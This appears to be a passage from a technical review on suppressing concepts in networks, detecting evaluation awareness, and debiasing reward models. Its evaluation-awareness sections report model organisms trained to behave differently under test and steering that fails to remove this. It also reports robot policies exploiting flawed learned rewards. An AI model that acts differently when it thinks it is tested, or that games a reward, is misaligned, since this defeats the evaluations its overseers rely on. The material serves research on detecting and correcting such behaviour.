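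A change in behaviour shows that the controller responds to the intervention, but any signal that changed with the intervention could be the cause. In the pen task, for instance, the controller failed at new table heights, and Zhao and colleagues had to shift the joint readings separately to find out which input was at fault.

If behaviour stays the same when the signal is changed, the controller did not depend on that signal in the situations tested. The result means little unless the intervention separates the signal from whatever normally accompanies it. For example, engineers would learn nothing by switching on the brake light while the car is already braking. They would need to switch it on while the road is clear, and off while the car is slowing down for a pedestrian.

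### A testing protocol

The tests catch different errors, so an auditor should combine them, starting with the cheapest:

1. Write down whether the concept should be absent, unrecoverable or unused, at which point in the system and on what data. This prevents a result about one claim from passing as proof of another.
2. Train new probes of several kinds on examples that played no part in fitting the filter. This catches filters that only defeat the probe or the sample they were fitted to.
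3. Repeat the probes within each task class, and report each class separately. This catches leakage that the overall figure hides.
4. Apply the filter to a clean model, trained on data in which the concept does not vary. If its behaviour changes, the filter is damaging the task or introducing the concept.
5. Erase or replace the concept inside the network, and compare the effect with a random change of equal size. This catches general damage that looks like use of the concept, and the clean model from the previous step shows how much of the remaining effect could come from correlated features.
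6. Change the concept in the input or the environment. For text, rewrite twice and check both versions for changes in other attributes. This catches use that the probes missed, and it can also show that information the probes found has no effect.
7. Measure performance where the concept and the task label disagree. This catches a shortcut that works well on average because such cases are rare.
8. If the system is a reward model, repeat the tests on answers from a policy trained against it, since these can differ from the answers in the original audit.

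## What happens when a concept is suppressed inside a trained policy?

Engineers can also suppress a concept by editing a trained policy's activations while it runs, without changing its weights. They can switch this filter off at any time, but the policy's later layers have not adapted to it.

The simplest change, known as *steering*, is to subtract a fixed vector $v$ with some strength $\alpha$:

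$$h' = h - \alpha v$$

Null-space projection removes each activation's component along the concept direction, whereas steering subtracts the same vector from every activation, even when the concept is absent. For example, if the first coordinate represents the concept, subtracting $(3, 0)$ turns $(3, 1)$ into $(0, 1)$, but it also turns $(0, 1)$ into $(-3, 1)$, which may be unlike any activation that occurred in training.

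### A maze agent that ignored its goal

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, tried suppressing a concept in a network that moves an agent through mazes. Other researchers had trained the network by reinforcement learning to reach a piece of cheese, which was always near the top-right corner during training. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the corner. In about 5,000 mazes where the two routes diverged, it reached the cheese 71% of the time.

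Halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids, or *channels*, each a rough map of the maze. In 11 of them, the researchers found high activations at the location of the cheese. They replaced the activations in these 11 channels with those from another maze. If the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes. If it was in the same place, the move changed in 11%, so the channels carried mainly the cheese's location and a little other information.

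To suppress the cheese, Mini and colleagues recorded the activations at the start of a maze with and without it. The difference is the "cheese vector", which they subtracted at every step. At the starting square, this gives exactly the activations of a maze with no cheese:

$$h_{\text{cheese}} - (h_{\text{cheese}} - h_{\text{no cheese}}) = h_{\text{no cheese}}$$

Once the agent moves, the fixed vector is only an approximation, but it still substantially reduced the probability of moving towards the cheese at the forks of 100 mazes.

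Adding the cheese vector had no effect. A second vector, for the top-right corner, showed the opposite pattern. Adding it made the agent more likely to head for the corner, but subtracting it did not make the agent less likely to do so. A vector that can strengthen a behaviour therefore cannot necessarily be used to remove it.

The researchers could often send the agent to the matching place in the maze by raising one activation in one of the 11 channels that tracked the cheese. Doing this in all 11 channels worked slightly better, and moving the cheese itself worked better still, so other parts of the network must also have carried its location. Switching off only the 11 channels could leave those parts working. The cheese vector covers all 128 channels, so it can remove the signal from channels that nobody has identified.

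### One channel for several targets

In a 2026 follow-up, researchers trained a smaller network on Heist, a game in which the agent collects up to three keys (blue, green, then red) and then a gem. They placed each object in turn at the end of the same corridor and found no channel dedicated to any one of them; the same channels responded to all four, but at different levels. They also found no separate components for the objects when they used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as combinations of a few components.

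Switching off one unit cannot exclude one target from such a network. Suppose a channel's activation is 1 for a blue key, 2 for a green key and 3 for a red key. Setting it to zero removes the distinction between all three, while subtracting 1 gives a green key the activation of a blue one. The researchers saw a similar confusion in a maze without locks, where the agent went to the blue key first in 93% of trials without intervention. When they added 4.8 to every activation in one layer, it went to the green key first in 94%.

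Strongly negative activations in this network marked the areas the agent still had to visit, and they rose towards zero as it collected the objects there, so zero was not a neutral value. When the researchers set the activations for part of the map to zero, they suppressed that place rather than a key, and the agent avoided it whichever object it contained. These results come from one game and one small network, so other agents with several goals may work differently.

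### Blocking French without removing it

In a language model, a sparse autoencoder breaks the activations $h$ into many components, which researchers usually call features:

$$h = b + \sum_f a_f(h)\,d_f + e$$

Each component has a fixed direction $d_f$ and an activation $a_f(h)$ that is zero or positive. The vector $b$ is constant, and $e$ is the part the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Typically only hundreds of components, out of tens of thousands or more, are active at once. Engineers switch a component off by subtracting $a_f(h)\,d_f$ from $h$, which changes nothing on inputs where the component is inactive. They can make the same edit in a reward model.

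The remainder $e$ limits what this can achieve because, as *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) points out, no change to the components can affect it. If $e$ is a fifth as long as $h$, for instance, any information about the concept in $e$ passes through the filter.

*Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* (2026) reports that switching off a single component specific to French in Gemma 3, an open-weight language model, suppressed the model's French output. The model could still understand French, and its general reasoning, measured by the exam-style benchmark MMLU, remained intact.

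The filter succeeds if the designer only wanted to stop the model from answering in French, but not if the aim was to stop French text from influencing the model, because a model that understands a French instruction can still act on it and reply in English. An auditor who looked only at the language of the answers would miss that influence. The paper suggests that other edits to activations, and perhaps even fine-tuning, might also change a model's output without changing its knowledge, but presents this as an open question.

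### Suppressing the recognition of a test

Pre-release tests of a language model can mislead developers if the model behaves differently when its input looks like a test. Developers can try to prevent this by suppressing the concept "this is a test" during the evaluation. To find out whether this works, researchers need a model whose behaviour under test they already know.

Hua and colleagues built such a model by training it to add type hints, optional labels in Python code, during tests but not in ordinary use. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reports that steering the model towards ordinary use reduced this behaviour. The steering vector is the average difference in activations between the two prompts in each of 16 pairs. In one prompt the model is told that it is talking to a real user, and in the other that it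 is talking to an AI evaluator.

Donnelly and colleagues applied this kind of vector to a model that reacts to a wider range of tests. They trained Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model, on about 164,000 invented documents about a family of AI models that add a section sign (§) to their answers whenever they detect a test. Further training taught the model to add the sign without discussing the test in its written reasoning. The researchers took the steering vector from the model before any of this training, so the vector could not encode the learned behavior of adding the sign.

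The table shows how often the sign appeared in the answers. For the last column, the researchers told the model in its instructions that this was not an evaluation, instead of steering it.

| Prompts | No steering | Steered towards ordinary use | Told it was not an evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 99.7% | 90.6% | 0.1% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 99.9% | 79.1% | 0.5% |
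| BBH (reasoning tasks) | 63.2% | 37.9% | 0.9% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 5.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| WildChat (real conversations) | 14.8% | 0.9% | 0.2% |

Steering nearly eliminated the sign where it was already rare, but left it in most answers to exam questions. This is partly because the sign was more common in those answers to begin with. Steering reduced the odds of the sign roughly thirtyfold on both MMLU and HarmBench, but before steering, the odds on MMLU were over 300 to 1 in favor of the sign. The difference in initial odds cannot explain the result on BBH, where steering reduced the odds less than threefold.

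The wording of the instructions also mattered. The sign still appeared in 98.3% of the model's MMLU answers when the instructions said it was in deployment, but in only 0.1% when they said that this was not an evaluation. Donnelly and colleagues note that a deployed model could still be under evaluation. A vector built by contrasting users with evaluators may similarly miss some of the features that make a prompt look like a test, such as a multiple-choice format.

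The vector that steered the model best did not predict when the sign would appear. Across four sets of prompts, its median AUC just before the model began to reason was 0.485, slightly worse than chance, so an auditor could not have used it to find the prompts that needed suppression.

### Stated recognition is a poor measure

Most models have no built-in marker that shows whether suppression worked. Evaluators usually check whether a model mentions the test in its reasoning or answer, but a model can distinguish tests from ordinary use without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) compared what six open-weight models represented internally about being tested with what they wrote about it. In every model, at least one layer separated test prompts from real conversations with an AUC above 0.7. But the correlation between this internal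 signal and what the model wrote about being tested stayed below 0.19 in every layer.

At least 93.9% of each model's answers gave no sign that the model had recognised a test. When the researchers steered models towards the concept of a test, signs of recognition became more common or more explicit. Steering towards ordinary use did not consistently reduce these signs, because they were already rare. A low rate of them after suppression would therefore be weak evidence that the suppression had worked.

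A newer model can identify tests more often when asked, yet mention them less often unprompted. Donnelly and colleagues cite tests by the UK AI Security Institute on two versions of Anthropic's Claude. When asked after an interaction, Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for the earlier Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned a test unprompted 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

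*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* (2026) describes a model trained to behave differently in tests. The researchers split the steering direction into one part for recognising the situation and another for choosing an action. Steering with a direction for the situation made the model act more often as it does in tests, without a proportional rise in how often it said it recognised the situation. Other experiments in the paper suggest that saying so reinforces the change in behaviour. Blocking these statements might therefore weaken the behaviour, but could not be relied on to remove it.

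Steering can also change more than the intended concept. In Kimi-K2.5, another open-weight model, a vector contrasting fiction with reality changed both the model's recognition of tests and the harmfulness of its behaviour. An evaluator using this vector could not tell which change had affected the results.

### Opposite effects in different models

Even when suppression reduces stated recognition, its effect on behaviour can be hard to predict. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, compare the problem to the Hawthorne effect, in which people behave differently when they know someone is watching. They trained a linear probe on passages of reasoning that did or did not mention a test, then used its direction to change three models. Unlike the other methods in this section, theirs edits the weights instead of filtering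 at run time, but the question about behaviour is the same.

Suppression worked by the usual measure, since stated recognition on new prompts fell from 17.7% to 0.8% in QwQ, from 22.9% to 6.2% in Qwen3 and from 11.7% to 0.9% in Distill-Qwen. The next table shows how often each model carried out harmful requests that named real institutions.

| Model | Unchanged | Recognition suppressed | Recognition strengthened |
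|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ | 36.2% | 28.8% | 56.3% |
| Qwen3 | 20.1% | 41.8% | 22.2% |
| Distill-Qwen | 12.0% | 9.4% | 27.5% |

Suppressing recognition made QwQ somewhat safer but doubled harmful compliance in Qwen3. The fall in Distill-Qwen is only about four requests out of 150, so it may be due to chance.

Abdelnabi and Salem suggest that Qwen3 had been complying less because it recognised tests. If so, strengthening that recognition should have reduced compliance, but compliance rose slightly. The edit may also have weakened Qwen3's refusals directly, since a direction learned from reasoning about tests can carry other information. In either case, an evaluator who suppresses test recognition cannot assume that the model would behave the same way in ordinary use.

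### Later layers compensate

Another difficulty is that the rest of the network can respond to a removal. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied this *self-repair* in a 7-billion-parameter language model. They gave it 1,209 prompts that asked for a fact, such as which sport a person played. For each prompt, they replaced one layer's output with that layer's output on unrelated prompts, then measured how the contributions of later layers changed.

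Researchers measured each layer's contribution to the *logit* of the model's preferred next word, which is the word's score before the model converts scores to probabilities. When they removed an attention layer that raised this score, a later attention layer often raised it more than before. Some late layers that normally lower the score also lowered it less. In the middle of the network, where the effect was strongest, these changes restored about 70% of the lost score. Removing a layer there that contributed 2 points, for example, would lower the final score by only about 0.6.

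The amount of compensation closely followed the size of the lost contribution. At layer 23 of 32, compensation explained 92% of the variance in how later contributions changed. Compensation was incomplete on average, so removing a layer still had an effect, but a much smaller one than the layer's own contribution would suggest. Removing a concept in amnesic probing can therefore have a small effect even when the model uses that concept.

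Self-repair differs from the redundancy in the maze network, where several channels tracked the cheese all the time. In the language model, some later layers contributed more only after the researchers removed an earlier one, so an engineer inspecting the intact network could overlook them.

McGrath and colleagues removed whole layers and left open whether networks also repair individual concepts. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) suggests that they might. In five of seven families of language models, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had added. Doubling a layer's contribution made the next layer oppose it more strongly. Removing the contribution could instead make the next layer add something in the same direction, especially early in the network.

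The correction was selective. Suppose engineers change the activations by a small amount $\Delta$ along one direction, and the next layer responds by adding $\lambda\Delta$. The total change is then

$$\Delta + \lambda\Delta = (1+\lambda)\Delta$$

With $\lambda = -1$, the next layer cancels the change completely, and with $\lambda = 0.5$ it increases the change by 50%. Patrawala and colleagues found many values of $\lambda$ near each of these two numbers among the directions that contributed most to a layer's output. Two concepts can therefore respond very differently to the same amount of subtraction. The researchers suggest, without having tested either idea, that this may be why steering sometimes needs very large vectors, and that engineers could look for directions that the next layer does not correct.

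Self-repair does not always undo suppression. In Gemma 3, switching off one component was enough to block French output. Where self-repair does undo it, engineers can apply the filter again at every later layer, as Belrose and colleagues did with LEACE, although a layer could still restore the concept in a nonlinear form.

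## Can a bias be removed from a trained reward model?

Developers can edit a reward model's activations just as they edit a policy's. A reward model outputs only a score, so the effect of an edit is easier to measure. Developers can also use the corrected score to train any number of policies. Most of this work targets biases toward length, formatting, flattery and confident wording.

### How length and flattery enter the score

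Comparisons record which answer people chose, but not why. Suppose people chose the longer of two answers 70% of the time, because longer answers more often covered everything in the question. A reward model that measured only which answer was longer would fit these choices best by giving the longer one a lead of

$$\ln\frac{0.7}{0.3} \approx 0.85 \text{ points}$$

A reward model that also measured completeness could predict people's choices better, and would need to rely on length less or not at all. But length is much easier to measure, so the model may keep relying on it. A bias toward flattery or confidence can arise the same way, for instance if people who cannot check an answer choose the one that agrees with them or sounds surer.

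A small share of misleading comparisons can give a reward model a formatting bias. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, added pairs of answers to a large preference dataset. The answers in each pair were identical except that one had bold text or a list, and the label falsely marked that one as better. The bold pairs made up 0.7% of the training data and the list pairs 1.4%. The resulting reward model scored the bold version of an answer higher 89.0% of the time and the list version 92.5% of the time. Without the added pairs, these figures were 49.0% and 52.5%. The model could fit the false labels only by rewarding the formatting, because nothing else distinguished the two answers.

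In another test, the researchers inserted the flattering phrase "Yes, you are right." into 80% of the training data. When the phrase appeared in the preferred answer 70% of the time, the reward model was right on 86.4% of ordinary test pairs, but only 79.7% of pairs where the worse answer contained the phrase. When it appeared in the preferred answer only 30% of the time, accuracy instead rose from 82.3% on ordinary pairs to 90.7% on pairs where the worse answer contained the phrase.

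A reward model can learn to prefer longer answers even when the preferred answers in its training data are not longer on average. In one dataset of about 80,000 comparisons, the preferred answers averaged 623 tokens and the rejected ones 707, including the prompt. Scores from a reward model trained on this dataset had a correlation of 0.533 with length on RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies the style of correct and incorrect answers. Li and colleagues conclude that the usual training objective tends to produce a length bias. The correlation is not conclusive, because longer answers in the benchmark may also be better in other ways.

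### Why more comparisons may not help

*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) uses the term *reward confusion* for causal confusion in a learned reward. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) tested whether enough comparisons would remove it, using three simulated robots. One had to reach a target with its arm, one to feed a person with a spoon, and one to scratch an itch on a person's arm.

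The researchers labelled 52,326 comparisons per task using a known "true" reward. They trained a reward model on these labels, then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true one.

| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
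| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

Poor optimisation was not to blame, because on every task the learned reward gave the failing policy a higher score than the successful one.

The feeding task shows why the amount of data matters less than what it covers. In simplified form, let $d$ be the spoon's position relative to the mouth, positive in front of the face and negative behind it. The true reward is highest when the distance $|d|$ is zero. But nearly all the recorded movements stayed in front of the face, where

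$$-|d| = -d$$

A reward of $-d$ therefore fits nearly all the comparisons, but it keeps rising as the spoon passes the mouth and moves behind the head. It would fit another million comparisons from in front of the face equally well. The learned reward did encourage the robot to move the spoon behind the person's head.

Removing irrelevant inputs from the reward model, such as joint angles and speeds, greatly improved performance on the reaching task. It did not help with feeding, because the misleading input was the spoon's position, which the reward model needs. In a separate feeding test, withholding observations of the food from the reward model reduced success from 97.3% to 4.0%. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time without observing the food, so the policy itself did not need this input.

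On the scratching task, the learned reward still failed after the researchers collected more comparisons, enlarged the network, removed irrelevant inputs and used error-free labels. Performance improved greatly only when they added an input that recorded whether the robot had just scratched successfully. The original inputs were enough to work this out, but the network had not learned to combine them.

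### One direction in five reward models

New data may not fix a bias, so engineers can try to remove it from the trained network. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tried this on five language reward models in *One Bias After Another*. The oldest, from 2023, is based on DeBERTa. The other four are much stronger and are built on the open-weight language models Llama or Qwen. One of these comes from the research institute AllenAI, and three belong to the Skywork family.

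The researchers find a bias direction from two sets of answers that differ in the unwanted property. They record the final-layer representation of each answer at its last token and take the difference between the two average representations, scaled to length 1:

$$p = \frac{\mu_{+} - \mu_{-}}{\lVert \mu_{+} - \mu_{-} \rVert}$$

They then remove the component of each new representation $h$ along this direction:

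$$h' = h - \alpha\,(p^{\top}h)\,p$$

With $\alpha = 1$, this is an ordinary orthogonal projection. For several biases at once, they first make the directions perpendicular to one another.

One can work out the effect on the score if the reward model's last step is a weighted sum, $r = u^{\top}h + b$. The corrected score is then

$$r' = r - \alpha\,(u^{\top}p)(p^{\top}h)$$

Here $p^{\top}h$ measures how much of the property the answer has, and $u^{\top}p$ measures how strongly the score depends on the direction $p$. At $\alpha = 1$ this dependence disappears, whether the model rewarded or penalised the property. At $\alpha = 1.5$ it has the opposite sign and half its original strength. The score's dependence on anything else that varies along $p$ changes in the same way.

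For the length test, a language model answered grade-school maths questions from the GSM8K dataset. The researchers collected correct and incorrect answers of similar length (171 and 184 words on average), then had the language model rewrite each correct answer to be much longer (477 words). The bias direction runs from the short correct answers to the long ones. A reward model unaffected by length should prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one equally often, whether the correct answer is short or long.

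| Reward model | Correct answer short: before | After | Correct answer long: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 45.8% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 81.9% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 75.3% | 67.7% | 69.8% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 78.9% | 67.5% | 75.9% |

DeBERTa appeared to be good at maths when the correct answer was long, but it did no better than chance when the answers were of similar length. Removing the direction ended its preference for longer answers, but the model still could not tell correct maths answers from incorrect ones.

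The four newer models were instead less accurate when the correct answer was long. Their developers had curated the training data to prevent a preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues regard the result as overcorrection. Removing the length direction narrowed the accuracy gap in all four models, with little effect on accuracy for short answers.

The direction found on maths answers also worked on RewardBench2, a benchmark that covers chat, reasoning and safety. The rank correlation between length and DeBERTa's score fell from 0.611 to 0.067. In the newer models, the correlation was already positive before the edit, between 0.267 and 0.465, and rose slightly after it. These models therefore penalise padding in maths answers but don't score longer answers lower in general. A positive correlation may be appropriate on RewardBench2 if its longer answers tend to be better.

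Removing the length direction lowered mean accuracy on RewardBench2 from 70.1% to 69.3%. Accuracy was also 69.3% after removing the length, hedging and answer-position directions together with the confidence directions described below. A statistical test ruled out a loss of more than five percentage points, but that is a generous margin, since about five points separated the top five models on the leaderboard. AllenAI's model lost 1.9 points from the length edit alone.

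The researchers applied INLP to check whether removing one direction is enough. For AllenAI's model, the AUC for telling long answers from short ones fell from 0.996 to 0.509 after a single removal. For the smallest Skywork model, it fell only from 1.000 to 0.770, so that model must also represent length along other directions.

### Hedging and stated confidence

Reward models also tend to penalise admissions of doubt. When Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the correct answers only, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. Removing a direction for hedging reduced this penalty to within two points of zero in the four newer models, and turned it into a small bonus in DeBERTa.

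Ideally, an edited reward model would still favour a direct answer when the answer is correct and a hedged one when it is doubtful. One sign of this is a stronger preference for directness on questions the model can answer correctly. On a set of general-knowledge questions, Skywork-Qwen-8B scored the direct version of the correct answer above the hedged version 95.0% of the time when it could identify that answer, and 78.9% of the time when it could not. After the edit, these figures were 72.0% and 32.4%. The gap grew from 16.1 to 39.6 percentage points, revealing a useful distinction that the overall preference for directness had hidden.

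A second test measured *calibration*, or how well stated confidence matches accuracy. The researchers made three versions of each correct answer by adding a line that stated low, medium or high confidence, and recorded which version the reward model scored highest. They correlated this choice with whether the model had picked the correct answer from the available options. The table shows the correlation at different strengths of removal.

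| Reward model | No removal | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 | 0.008 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.146 | 0.000 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 | 0.055 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 | −0.005 |
| DeBERTa | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.035 | 0.037 |

Full removal ($\alpha = 1$) more than doubled the correlation in Skywork-Qwen-8B, but increasing $\alpha$ to 1.5 nearly eliminated the correlation. This may be because, by the formula above, the score at $\alpha = 1.5$ depends on the confidence directions in reverse. In the two Llama-based models, full removal was already harmful, probably because those directions also carried useful information about accuracy. The best strength differs between models, so an engineer needs questions with known answers to find it.

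### Why agreement with the user is harder to remove

The researchers studied a simple form of flattery, in which the user suggests an answer and the reward model scores answers that agree or disagree with it. They first selected questions on which the reward model scored the correct answer highest when the user suggested nothing. When the user then suggested a wrong answer, Skywork-Qwen-8B favoured it least often, in 24% of cases, and DeBERTa most often, in 63%.

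Removing a direction for agreement reduced harmful agreement, where the reward model agrees with a user who is wrong, in 17 of 20 combinations of model and dataset. But it also reduced useful agreement, where the user is right and the reward model would otherwise be wrong, in 18 of the 20. On a collection of reasoning tasks, Skywork-Qwen-8B's harmful agreement fell from 36.5% to 16.0%, while its useful agreement fell from 57.0% to 16.8%. On maths questions, AllenAI's model got worse on both measures, with harmful agreement rising from 75.6% to 88.7% and useful agreement falling from 96.3% to 27.6%.

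A shared direction can produce this trade-off. For example, suppose a reward model gives 2 points to the answer it would favour on its own and adds 3 points to any answer that agrees with the user.

| Situation | Score of correct answer | Score of wrong answer | Choice with bonus | Choice without bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User wrong, model right on its own | 2 | 3 | Wrong | Correct |
| User right, model wrong on its own | 3 | 2 | Correct | Wrong |

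The agreement bonus is the same in both rows, so removing it corrects the first choice but makes the second one wrong. An edit that removed only harmful agreement would also have to depend on whether the user is right, and a direction for agreement does not contain that information.

The INLP analysis supports this explanation. A linear probe on the final layer distinguished harmful agreement from useful agreement poorly, with AUCs from 0.491 to 0.771, while the same kind of probe could usually identify long answers almost perfectly.

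Fein and colleagues also classify sensitivity to writing style as too complex for a linear fix. They found that reward models give slightly higher or lower scores to text typical of particular language models, with correlations averaging about 0.1. The INLP results are less convincing here, because they suggest that style is about as easy to remove as length. Probes could detect style with AUCs between 0.659 and 0.850, and removing one direction lowered these to between 0.534 and 0.621.

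### Correcting the score

The simplest alternative is to adjust the reward model's output without changing the network. A fixed *length penalty* subtracts a set amount per character, such as a thousandth of a point. *Post-hoc calibration*, which Huang and colleagues introduced, estimates the correction from data. It treats each score as an unbiased reward plus a term that depends only on length, fits a curve of score against length, and subtracts the curve. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) also models the relation between length and reward explicitly.

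A curve of reward against length that is fitted to answers from many prompts can give the wrong correction within one prompt. Suppose an easy prompt has answers of 100 and 200 words that both score 1, and a hard prompt has answers of 500 and 600 words that both score 5. Length doesn't affect the score within either prompt, but a straight line fitted to all four answers rises by 0.94 points per hundred words. Subtracting that line makes the shorter answer score higher for both prompts.

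Fein and colleagues compared post-hoc calibration with their own method, which removes a direction, on 512 prompts with 64 candidate answers each. They fitted both corrections on answers to 293 other prompts from the same benchmark. Across all prompts together, calibration reduced the average correlation between answer length and score from 0.316 to 0.037. Within prompts, the correlation was 0.10 before any correction, 0.12 after calibration and 0.04 after removing the direction. The correlation within prompts matters more when developers use the reward model to choose among answers to the same question.

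On maths questions with 64 candidate answers each, the highest-scoring answer was correct 62.1% of the time with the original reward models, 61.2% after calibration and 62.8% after removing the direction. Almost all of the improvement came from DeBERTa, and the other four models changed by at most 0.2 points.

### Correcting individual neurons or components

Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, edit single neurons throughout the network. Their method, CIRM, targets five properties: length, number of paragraphs, exclamation marks, bold text and the share of words repeated from the prompt. For each property, it finds the neurons whose activations correlate with it most strongly, then replaces each neuron's activation with its median over a set of examples. Two answers to the same prompt then have identical activations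 $m^{*}$ in those neurons, and the comparison becomes

$$r(x_1, m^{*}) - r(x_2, m^{*})$$

where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the two prompt–answer pairs. The edits affect less than 2% of neurons. The method selects neurons by correlation, however, so a neuron that responds to useful detail can qualify because detailed answers are longer.

The table below gives accuracy for FsfairX, a reward model based on Llama 3. RewardBench is an earlier version of RewardBench2. On RM-Bench, the correct answer has the more elaborate style in the Easy split and the plainer style in the Hard split, so a model that ignores style should score about the same on both.

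| Correction | RewardBench, better answer shorter | RewardBench, better answer longer | RM-Bench Easy | RM-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.9% | 95.1% | 88.4% | 49.8% |
| Length penalty | 85.1% | 93.5% | 82.4% | 59.6% |
| Post-hoc calibration | 86.0% | 93.5% | 59.6% | 80.1% |
| CIRM | 78.0% | 95.3% | 89.0% | 49.0% |

Shinoda and colleagues stress that CIRM avoids the trade-offs of the other corrections, but for this model that is mainly because it changed very little. Calibration overcorrected on RM-Bench, turning a preference for elaborate answers into one for plain answers. On GRM, a smaller reward model, CIRM raised accuracy on the Hard split from 45.7% to 47.6%.

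CIRM also made one targeted bias worse. When the better answer had fewer paragraphs, accuracy fell from 75.6% to 74.9% for FsfairX and from 90.7% to 89.6% for GRM. The researchers suggest that edits for different biases may interfere with one another.

In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) use sparse autoencoders to target formatting more precisely. They had a language model write 500 answers in Markdown, a simple markup for headings, lists and bold text, and then remove only the markup. An autoencoder component scores highly if it is much more active on the Markdown versions and the difference varies little between pairs. SteerRM sets the ten highest-scoring components to zero and rebuilds the activations from the rest. Most of the high-scoring components were in layers 1 to 3, and one responded to the double asterisks that mark bold text.

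Across six Llama-based reward models, average accuracy on the Hard split rose from 46.2% to 53.5%. Accuracy fell by 5.1 percentage points on the Easy split, to 83.0%, and by 1.0 point on the Normal split, where both answers have the same format. The gap between Easy and Hard shrank from about 42 points to 29. Much of the preference for style remained, perhaps because the answers also differ in ways other than Markdown.

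Sun and colleagues also tried subtracting the average difference between Markdown and plain activations at each layer. This reduced overall accuracy to between 47.6% and 59.5%, and in one Skywork model, accuracy on the Easy split fell from 88.9% to 20.8%. Their conclusion that effective debiasing requires sparse components is too strong, because Fein and colleagues lost little accuracy when they projected out an average difference once, in the final layer. Subtracting a fixed vector at several layers can remove the same difference more than once, because each layer's difference includes what earlier layers passed on.

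Components that are safe to remove from one reward model may matter more in another. The researchers found components in a Skywork model and removed the same ones from a model called Tulu. Tulu's accuracy rose from 33.9% to 62.3% on the Hard split, but fell from 91.9% to 54.2% on the Easy split and from 73.8% to 63.4% on the Normal split. Tulu may have been using these components to score how clearly an answer was organised.

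### Training a less biased reward model

Developers who can retrain the reward model can discourage a bias from the start. *ODIN* (2024) gave the network a separate output head for length, alongside the one for quality, and penalised linear correlation between reward and length. Li and colleagues object that such a penalty misses nonlinear relations. Their own method, DIR, aims to maximise

$$I(\text{preference};\, x, y_1, y_2) - \lambda\, I(\text{preference};\, b)$$

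where $I$ is mutual information, $\text{preference}$ is the reward model's choice between answers $y_1$ and $y_2$ to prompt $x$, and $b$ is the unwanted property, such as which answer is longer. Ordinary training on comparisons already increases the first term. To reduce the second, a small classifier learns to predict $b$ from the difference between the two answers' representations, and the reward model learns to make that prediction fail. As in adversarial erasure, the classifier can fall behind the changing representation.

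DIR worked well on the planted formatting bias. The reward model scored the bold version higher 51.2% of the time and the list version 52.0%, close to the ideal of 50%. DIR had much less effect on length. The correlation between length and score on RM-Bench fell only from 0.533 to 0.468, although this was the lowest value among the methods compared. The planted bias came from a small set of pairs that differed only in formatting, whereas length in ordinary answers accompanies many real differences in content, which a reward model should continue to use.

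DIR also corrected each bias less when it targeted two at once. With flattery planted in 40% of the data, accuracy on pairs whose worse answer contained the flattering phrase was 82.6% after ordinary training, 88.6% when DIR targeted only flattery, and 84.4% when it targeted both flattery and length. The length correlation was 0.481 after ordinary training, 0.424 when DIR targeted only length, and 0.445 when it targeted both. Overall accuracy on RM-Bench was still highest with both corrections.

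### What the benchmarks measure

RewardBench, RewardBench2 and RM-Bench test how a reward model ranks fixed answers that predate the correction. Choosing the best of 64 candidates is closer to ordinary use, but the candidates still come from a language model that hasn't been trained to raise the corrected reward model's score.

The robot experiments show how much such tests can miss. On the reaching task, the reward model correctly scored folding the arm below reaching the target and got 96.6% of new comparisons right. But the trained policy earned a high score by folding the arm and then spinning it very fast, which the recorded movements did not include. With noisy labels, reward models that were 99.5% accurate on held-out comparisons sometimes led to worse policies than 98.5% accurate models trained on less data.

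Shinoda and colleagues also trained language models with their corrected rewards, and found that a reward model's benchmark accuracy did not predict the quality of the resulting policy. A 70-billion-parameter reward model had the highest accuracy on both of their benchmarks, but policies trained on its choices often did worse than policies trained on the choices of much smaller, corrected models.
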